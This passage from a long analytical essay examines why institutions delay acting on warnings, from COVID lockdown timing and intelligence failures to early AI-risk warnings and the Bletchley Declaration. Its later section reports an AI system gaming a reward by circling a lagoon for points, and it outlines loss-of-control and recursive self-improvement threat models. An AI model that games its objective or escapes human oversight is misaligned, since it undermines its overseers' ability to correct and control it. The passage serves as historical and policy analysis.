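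The Panel also criticised governments, too many of which took a "wait and see" approach after the declaration. Its members called February 2020 "a lost month", according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. By the Panel's dates, the WHO lost eight days before declaring the emergency, and the governments that waited lost about four weeks afterwards. The declaration came with recommendations, but countries faced no penalty for ignoring them. Declaring the emergency on 22 January would have helped only if governments had used the extra time.

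This was harder than it looks in hindsight. In 2009 the WHO declared an emergency over a new strain of flu that turned out milder than people feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating. Officials who hesitated in February 2020 had in mind both that episode and the earlier coronavirus outbreaks, which countries had contained. But they could have calculated how much harm waiting would do.

### The arithmetic of delay

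Suppose that the number of infected people doubles every T days. If N₀ people have the disease today, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose also that a measure stops the growth as soon as it takes effect, and that the total harm is proportional to the number infected at that moment. A delay of D days then multiplies the harm by

2^(D/T).

With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a week contains two doublings, so waiting a week makes the harm four times as large.

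| Delay | Doubling every 3.5 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 weeks | 16 times | 4 times |
| 4 weeks | 256 times | 16 times |

An error in the doubling time therefore greatly changes the estimated harm from delay. In mid-March 2020 the British government's scientific advisers thought cases might be doubling every five to six days, but later estimates were closer to three. A week's delay multiplies the harm by 2.2 if cases double every six days, and by 5 if they double every three.

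As long as an epidemic keeps growing, each further week of delay leads to more deaths than all the previous weeks combined. Each year of delay on asbestos, by contrast, added roughly the same number of deaths.

Waiting for better evidence also does more harm in an epidemic, because the evidence consists of more people falling ill. If cases double every 3.5 days, officials who want to see ten times as many before they act will wait about twelve days. Factory inspectors, by contrast, could learn more by examining the existing workers and their records.

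The evidence also arrives late. Suppose that 1 per cent of infected people die, three weeks after catching the disease. The first death then suggests that about 100 people had the disease three weeks ago. That number has since doubled six times, so about 6,400 people have it now. Health workers might have traced the contacts of 100 people, but they could hardly do it for 6,400, so the government has to use measures that restrict everyone. Even if those measures work perfectly, deaths will keep rising for about three weeks.

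The formula does not account for growth slowing when frightened people stay at home, or when so many have had the disease that the virus has few new people to infect. It also does not show whether a measure does more good than harm. A government still has to weigh the chance that an outbreak will die out by itself, as one did in 1976.

### The British estimate of 23,000 deaths

Britain told people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and imposed a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett published her second report, on how the country's four governments made their decisions, in November 2025. She concluded that the response was often "too little, too late", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* reported that she too described February 2020 as a "lost month".

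The health department gave ministers "misleading assurances", and people widely believed that Britain was well prepared, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The department was responsible for the plans and for telling the rest of the government how good they were. The Inquiry found that a compulsory lockdown had become unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one.

The report's most quoted figure comes from a model. England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent, if the lockdown had begun on 16 March, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. This matches an estimate that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. They fitted a model of transmission to data on cases, hospital patients and deaths, then ran it again with the lockdown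 a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure. Even if the model's assumptions are right, the earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

A 48 per cent reduction means that the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 1.9, which corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days. The simple formula, with a doubling time of 3.5 days, gives a factor of four. Much of the difference is probably because the epidemic was already slowing that week, as people followed the advice of 16 March or stayed at home of their own accord.

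Some critics go further and argue that infections were already falling when the lockdown began. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths to estimate when those people had caught the virus. Daily deaths in England peaked about two weeks after the lockdown began, but people who died had typically been infected more than three weeks before. He concluded that fatal infections were probably falling before 23 March. If so, the model credits the compulsory lockdown with some of the effect of voluntary changes. The objection is serious, but it concerns which measure worked. If advice was enough to make infections fall, giving it a week earlier would also have saved many lives. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Hallett held a similar view, that voluntary steps before 16 March might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

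The model is also based on the assumption that people would have obeyed as readily on 16 March as they did a week later, when they had seen more deaths. Nobody can test this. Fear of the disease was much of the reason people complied, and they were less afraid a week earlier, so the true saving may have been smaller.

A third objection is that the count stops on 1 July. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the autumn, so some of the 23,000 deaths might only have been postponed. This effect was probably modest, because only about 6 per cent of adults in England had antibodies by July 2020. A smaller first wave would therefore have left the population only slightly more exposed to the second. People who caught the virus later also received better treatment, and vaccination began that December.

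The estimate leaves out the harm that lockdowns did to schooling, work and other medical care. Starting a week earlier would have added a week of this harm if the lockdown had ended on the same date. But with about half as many infections to bring down, the government might have been able to lift the lockdown sooner.

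## How researchers explain institutional delay, 1962 to 2020

Lucy Deane, Bert Dunn and Raghuram Rajan each gave a sound warning to an organisation that could have acted on it but did not. Since the 1960s, historians, political scientists and former officials have tried to explain why this happens. Some think organisations fail to recognise the danger, while others think leaders recognise it but have reasons to wait.

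### Signals and noise

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the attack still came as a surprise. She worked mainly from the 39 volumes of the congressional hearings of 1945–46, according to History News Network.

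Wohlstetter used "signal" for a clue that pointed to the real attack and "noise" for everything that pointed elsewhere. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, so the message stood out less then than it does now. On 27 November Washington told the army commander in Hawaii that hostile action was possible at any moment. He expected sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb.

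Splitting the clues among several offices makes them harder to recognise. In an invented case, the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 500. There are three kinds of clue, each of which turns up in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks, independently of the others. An office that sees one clue should multiply the odds of an attack, 1 to 499, by nine. That gives a probability of less than 2 per cent, which few commanders would act on. An office that sees all three clues should multiply by nine three times:

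(1 / 499) × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 1.46

Odds of 1.46 to 1 equal a probability of about 59 per cent. Three offices could each judge their own clue correctly and still miss an attack that one office with all three clues would have expected.

The political scientist Erik Dahl (2013) disputes how well this describes real attacks. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he compared intelligence failures with successes and found that warnings succeed when intelligence is precise and leaders are willing to act on it. Better analysis or more imagination matters less. The Battle of Midway, in June 1942, met both conditions. American codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF. To check that AF was Midway, they had the island report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and a Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed his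 codebreakers and had aircraft carriers waiting.

Reviewers disagree about what Dahl concluded on Pearl Harbor. According to a review from Air University Press, he found that commanders lacked precise intelligence. According to one in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that they had the information but were not receptive to it. The first reading weakens Wohlstetter's account more, because better sorting cannot reveal a clue that nobody has collected. Her idea may fit Three Mile Island better than Pearl Harbor, since engineers had already described the exact fault in writing.

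### Leaders who hear a warning and do not act

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He doubted that reorganising the agencies would help. For example, if a government appoints a devil's advocate to challenge every consensus, leaders may learn to treat the challenge as a ritual.

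Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and he denied it each time. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars, so at one forecast a year he was right about 96 per cent of the time. A leader who judges advisers by how often they are right will prefer him to someone who predicted five wars, two of which happened.

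False alarms also hurt the person who raises them. Israeli commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. According to a footnote in Betts's article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May and lost credibility with his colleagues. He could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers and failed to persuade them in October.

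This example weakens Betts's case a little, because Elazar's colleagues had a reason to discount him. Their mistake may have come less from psychology than from following a sensible rule that was wrong in this case. A warning also has to pass through several stages before a leader can dismiss it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes the strategist Thomas Mahnken's four-part chain from an enemy action to a decision. If each part worked 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain would work only 41 per cent of the time.

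Alexander George and Jane Holl studied the gap between warning and response in a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. They argued that a leader who accepts a warning also has to decide what to do about it. If every option is burdensome or unpopular, the leader is tempted to find the warning unconvincing. Early warnings are easy to dismiss because the evidence is usually ambiguous while there is still plenty of time, and few options are left once it becomes clear.

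Rwanda is a well-known example. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded United Nations peacekeepers there, cabled headquarters in New York about an informant whose superiors had ordered him to register members of the Tutsi minority. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize a store of weapons, but headquarters forbade it because officials feared another disaster like the battle in Somalia three months earlier, in which eighteen American soldiers had died. The genocide began twelve weeks after the cable.

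The political scientist Stephen Stedman objected in 1995 that enthusiasts for preventive diplomacy underrated its costs and difficulty. Governments miss an opportunity only if the action they failed to take would have worked. Seizing one store of weapons might not have stopped the genocide in Rwanda, and governments were unwilling to send a larger force. This objection is serious, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because some responses to an ambiguous warning, such as gathering more information or drawing up plans, are inexpensive and easy to reverse.

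Waiting for certainty is rarely the right rule. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people fail to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyzes Pearl Harbor with a formal model in which an analyst must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more. Both choices carry risks, so the right moment to warn depends on how fast the situation is changing as well as how strong the evidence is.

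### What makes a warning persuasive

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treated warning as an attempt to persuade. They thought earlier studies were too quick to blame leaders for a lack of political will and paid too little attention to whether the warner had made a good case. They combined case studies of conflicts, such as the Rwandan genocide, with interviews of people who had given or received warnings.

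Researchers found that the effect of a warning depends on the sender, the message, the recipient and the circumstances. Officials pay more attention to sources they know and trust, and they are more likely to heed a warning that includes something they can do. If campaigners warn loudly about many countries, officials may discount all their warnings. Intelligence analysts can be so cautious that a reader is unsure whether they are warning of anything, a problem the IMF's economists also had.

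These findings give warners practical advice, but they include so many factors that researchers can easily explain any single case afterwards. If officials ignore a trusted expert with a clear message, for example, a researcher can blame unfavourable circumstances. Persuasion also cannot help when nobody has the power to respond. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an opinion article, argues that no single office in government or large companies has the authority to turn a warning into prevention. Nobody had a duty to answer Dunn's memo, for example.

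### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

Changing a technology becomes more expensive as other things come to depend on it. Lead in petrol, one of Collingridge's examples, allowed car makers to build engines with higher compression. Oil companies then designed their refineries around leaded fuel, and drivers bought cars that needed it. In the 1920s a ban would have affected a few companies, but fifty years later it meant changing refineries, filling stations and millions of engines.

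Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, because many effects are impossible to foresee. He advised governments to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply and to avoid depending on a single option. A city that buys ten buses of a new type can reverse the decision more easily than one that rebuilds all its depots for them.

In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman applies the dilemma to AI. He notes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new laws because they fear falling behind competitors or driving innovation abroad.

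Collingridge described a real difficulty, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for delay. In 1898 the British asbestos industry was still small and Deane already had evidence of harm, so the government had both the knowledge and the control that he thought rarely occur together, yet it did nothing for more than thirty years. By 1987 industry depended heavily on CFCs, and governments still controlled them through the Montreal Protocol.

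### Why early action may not pay

Politicians who want to win elections have to consider what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied this using data on American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they collected the incumbent party's vote share, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

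Their basic model was

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as consistent Republican voting or frequent flooding. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The model therefore shows whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county had received unusually large sums.

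Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the incumbent party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, at about $27,000 for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris.

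Healy and Malhotra then estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage over the next election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later cycles and allowed for interest and depreciation, the benefit rose to about $15 per dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

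The $15 figure is uncertain, because the standard error on the underlying estimate implies that a dollar of preparedness could have saved from about $2 to $13 in the first cycle. It is also an average, so if governments had already built the most useful defences, the next dollar would have saved less. Even a $2 saving is more than the dollar spent, but it leaves much less room for waste.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, question what the election results show about voters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent, and relief of 20 per cent. Even among Republicans and people with little trust in government, majorities chose prevention. Support for prevention fell only modestly after respondents read arguments for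 relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

Both findings can be true. Voters may like prevention without hearing about it, since the news covers rescues after a flood but not floods that a wall has stopped. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If they are right, politicians could gain votes by publicising their precautions. But people may favour prevention more in surveys than in elections, because a survey answer doesn't require them to give anything up. Politicians will have little incentive to prepare until they believe that prevention wins votes.

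Competition can have the same effect on companies and countries. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers keep accelerating despite their own researchers' warnings because each gains by continuing, no matter what the others do, although they would all be better off if they all held back. The working paper is preliminary, and its comparison of AI with nuclear weapons needs independent checking, but the basic mechanism is well established. The mechanism also fits Stalin's determination to have a bomb. It does not explain why a parliament that can bind every competitor at once still waits, as Britain's did over asbestos.

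### Regulators who depend on the industry

A regulator usually knows less about a product than the company that makes it. The company runs the tests, employs most of the specialists and decides which results to pass on. It can delay regulation without lying, by answering only the questions it is asked.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees do much of that work for it. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020, the House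 of Representatives' transportation committee reported that Boeing had not given the FAA the simulator result.

A regulator that depends on a company for information can still learn about bad results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst whenever a seller withholds information, sellers with good results will publish them, so silence becomes evidence of bad results. A regulator could do the same by refusing to approve anything without full test data. But this works only if the regulator knows which tests the company has run. The FAA could not draw conclusions from a missing result if it didn't know the result existed. Delegation had also coincided with decades of improving air safety, so depending on a company's information does not always lead to harm.

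The gap in knowledge may be larger for AI. Chesterman reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go to industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

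### Manufactured doubt

Companies can also delay action by making the evidence look weaker than it is. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this strategy from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. They relied heavily on internal documents that lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release, including one from 1969 in which an executive wrote that "doubt is our product".

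The strategy works because questioning a finding costs much less than establishing one. A tobacco company that wants to delay a rule can pay for research into other causes of cancer, publicise the few scientists who disagree, and call for more studies, all without having to prove that smoking is safe. Journalists who give both sides equal space then make scientists look evenly divided, and officials who have promised to act once scientists agree can wait indefinitely.

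Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people in several of these disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on research funding from 1979 and later questioned the evidence for global warming. Oreskes and Conway saw Seitz and his allies as Cold War scientists who acted more from fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism than for money.

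Researchers dispute some of the history. The physicist William Nierenberg led a 1983 report on climate change for the National Academy, and Oreskes and Conway accused him of playing down the danger. His son Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors replied in 2010 that the report reflected what most of its panel thought at the time.

Manufactured doubt can be hard to distinguish from honest doubt because both can be expressed in the same words. Critics of the swine flu programme were right to ask for more evidence in 1976, and a government that dismissed all sceptics as hired would miss valid objections like theirs. Documents showing that a company privately believed what it publicly denied can identify manufactured doubt, but they usually come to light decades later. Disclosure of funding helps sooner, although it shows only that a sceptic has an interest, not that the sceptic is wrong.

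### A checklist for credible warners

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy were both former White House officials, and Clarke had coordinated American counter-terrorism policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), they asked how a leader could recognise someone whose warnings deserved attention. They called such people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From past cases they drew about two dozen signs, grouped by whether they concerned the warning, the decision-makers, the warner or the critics.

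One of their cases is Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston. From 2000 he repeatedly told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Madoff reported steady profits almost every month, whether shares rose or fell. Markopolos calculated that Madoff's supposed strategy would have required more stock-index options than existed on the exchange.

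| Group | Some of the signs | Markopolos's warning |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | No precedent; a response is available | No fraud of this size had come to light before, but the SEC could have checked whether the trades existed |
| The decision-makers | Nobody clearly responsible; too complex for them | Boston and New York offices both handled complaints, and many staff did not understand options |
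| The warner | Expert, driven by data, anxious, often abrasive | He was a specialist who showed his calculations, feared for his safety and irritated officials |
| The critics | They reject the claim without refuting the data | Officials doubted his motives and trusted Madoff's reputation, but did not answer the calculations |

Madoff confessed in December 2008, and his customers lost nearly $20 billion that they had paid in. The next year, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had never verified his trading with an independent party. The last sign on the list, that critics have not answered the data, is the most useful in this case because it gives an official a next step, which is to check the data. An official does not need to decide whether to believe Markopolos before asking a clearing house for its records.

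The signs about personality are much weaker. Clarke and Eddy chose people whose warnings had come true, so they could not show how many anxious, data-driven experts had been wrong. One of their own examples, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was short of capital. In December 2010, with the same expertise and temperament, she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American local governments in the coming year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing close to that happened.

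The second half of *Warnings* covers people whose predictions had yet to be tested. For AI, Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that a machine more capable than people might undergo recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The resulting system could pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Clarke and Eddy thought the warning was worth investigating but did not claim to know it was right. They also proposed a small White House office responsible for finding such warnings and having them examined.

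Their checklist is harder to apply to Yudkowsky than to Markopolos. It lists the lack of a precedent and the apparent strangeness of a claim as reasons people might wrongly reject a warning, but most false predictions of doom also have these features. A request for trading records could have settled Markopolos's claim, but nobody could check Yudkowsky's in a similar way in 2017 because the machine he was worried about did not exist.

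### Which explanations make predictions?

An explanation of failed warnings is most useful if it helps predict which warnings will fail. Betts's account does this only if an observer measures a leader's openness before the outcome is known. Otherwise the observer will call leaders closed-minded because they ignored a warning, then explain that they ignored it because they were closed-minded. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance has a similar weakness, since researchers usually decide which deviations mattered after the accident.

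Half of Dahl's theory avoids the circularity of Betts's account. Dahl predicts that warnings with a specific place and date will prompt action more often than statements that hostilities are possible, and historians can check from dated records how precise a warning was. The other half, leaders' willingness to act, is circular in the same way as Betts's account.

Healy and Malhotra predict that governments will spend too little on preparedness. American spending on airport security after September 2001 seems to contradict this, but they suggest that it may be an exception because passengers can see airport security. Such an explanation could be used to defend almost any theory, but this one can be tested, because it implies that visible precautions should win votes. In the late 1990s the government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparedness, in a programme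 that involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could account for this.

Accounts based on industry's interests also make the testable prediction that resistance should weaken when the main companies have a substitute to sell. CFCs and asbestos both fit this prediction, but they are only two cases.

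None of these explanations predicts whether a warning is true. David Sencer's warning about swine flu in 1976 came from a trusted official, recalled a famous disaster, and offered a specific remedy. Research on persuasion suggests that the president would act on such a warning, and he did, but the pandemic never came. If governments made every warning more like Sencer's, they would respond faster to false alarms as well as to real dangers.

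## Warnings about AI up to the Bletchley Declaration, 1951 to 2023

The people who first warned about intelligent machines had no evidence comparable to the sick soldiers David Sencer could point to when he warned of a flu epidemic. In 1951 the world had only a few computers, and none of them could play chess well, so these people could only argue about what intelligent machines might do one day. The British government officially took up the concern seventy years later.

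### Turing, Wiener and Good

In May 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had broken German codes at Bletchley Park during the war, told BBC listeners that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as adding that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, but he did not ask anyone to act. He also told his May audience that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which gave officials little reason to hurry.

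Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to a practical warning. According to *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022), Wiener compared the new machines with the atomic bomb in 1948, and in 1950 he feared that some people would misuse them to control others. By 1960 he was worried about the machines themselves.

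Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. If that were true, people could always step in and change what it was doing. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy after studying past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

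Wiener then argued that people could lose control of a machine even if it was no more intelligent than they are. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands its method. To stop a machine in time, people need information as well as a switch. Wiener compared people without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. Turing had assumed that people would know which moments were strategic, but Wiener thought they might find out too late.

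His argument is the lead-time test applied to a single machine. Control works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, and 1.8 million unsold bottles will ruin the owner, so he has 180 days to stop it. If his accounts reach him after 90 days, he can stop the machines in time. If the surplus is three times as large, he has only 60 days and is bankrupt a month before he sees the figures, even though the off switch works in both cases. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines must improve in step with the machines' performance.

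He added that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, its owners had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. They could not always learn from experience whether they had. A learning machine for nuclear war could not practise on real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to practise on war games, and if the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

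Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later. He said a machine has no will of its own and does only what its program and data determine. This is true of the checkers program, but it doesn't answer Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will either and Wiener assumed only that the machine is fast and its instruction incomplete.

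In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, described what people now call recursive self-improvement. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

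An article on the technology site Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage often leave out the proviso. They also leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He was recommending the machine at least as much as he was warning about it. By 1998 he had changed his mind, and wrote in private notes that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

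None of these three men addressed a government or proposed a measure, so their warnings were weak. It is hard to say what a minister in 1965 could have usefully done beyond paying for research. Officials also had reason to distrust forecasts about AI. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1985 they still could not. Other forecasts were more accurate. Friends of Wiener's expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and in 1983, after 23 years, a computer called Belle earned an American master's rating.

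### The first government positions

Concern about powerful AI reached a wider public in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems do what people want. Thousands signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They asked for research priorities but did not call for new laws.

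President Obama's White House responded to such concerns in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report agreed with most industry experts that AI with general, human-like abilities was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because work on existing safety and security problems would also prepare the government for more extreme ones.

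If the danger was thirty years away and a response would take ten, waiting was reasonable. The argument that the policies would be the same either way is convincing for research and for hiring technical staff, which are useful in any case, but less convincing for a legal power to halt the training of a dangerous model. No government would create that power to deal with ordinary software faults, and a legislature could take years to pass it.

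Two months later OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, published a simple example of the problem Wiener had described. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle forever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat crashed repeatedly, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Nobody was in danger, but any competent person could check the result. It is a reasonable candidate for the first credible signal that trained systems can pursue a goal their makers did not intend, though it did not show a system working against its overseers.

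The British government went further than the White House in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. It said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with human-like general abilities whose goals do not match people's. It promised to assess long-term risks and to work with researchers and the security services on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes. This was arguably the first official warning about loss of control, but it filled only a few sentences of a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI superpower and did not ask companies to do anything.

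### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that did far better in many examinations than its predecessor. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter. It asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company the same year.

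On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the asbestos companies, which had tried to suppress evidence against their own product, the heads of these AI companies publicly endorsed the warning. Their companies still continued to build the technology, and the statement proposed no measure that would have stopped them.

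Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced in June that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety that autumn. In a speech on 26 October he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this now and that Britain would not rush to regulate. In the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, he called being honest about the risks "the right thing, not the easy thing", which was nearly the opposite of the view earlier ministers had taken about mad cow disease.

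In the same speech Sunak announced what became AISI. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million, and it opened during the summit. Its job was to test new models for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, as City A.M. reported in *AI*. It had no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on companies to grant it, much as the American aviation regulator had depended on Boeing. But for the first time the British government had its own specialists who could check a warning.

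### What the Bletchley Declaration says

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced an agreed statement on the first morning, and the British government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it. They included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

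The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI and the need to share them. It then turns to risks in daily life, listing human rights, fairness, privacy and bias among the matters that need attention. It reaches frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, only in the fourth paragraph. There the signatories say that substantial risks "may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

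The Bletchley Declaration warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This was a strong statement for the United States and China to make together, but it did not describe the catastrophe or say how likely it was. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear. The declaration expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where misuse is a more obvious danger than loss of control. It described deepening the understanding of the risks and of how to address them as "especially urgent".

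The Declaration is clearer about responsibility. It states that all actors have a role, but that the developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The signatories encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities.

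The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration made modest commitments of their own. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies, which could differ between countries. They would also support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, keep talking, and meet again in 2024. They resolved to identify and understand risks and "as appropriate act". The declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in little more than a thousand words, but does not name anyone who would decide what was appropriate.

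A government could have kept every promise in the Bletchley Declaration without passing a law or inspecting a model. The declaration sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release, and no deadlines apart from the next meeting. It gives companies no legal duties and sets no penalty for companies or countries that ignore it.

Governments were able to write thresholds. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an order requiring companies to report to the American government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That number was a crude measure of danger, but a company could tell whether a model exceeded it.

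### Plainer words elsewhere

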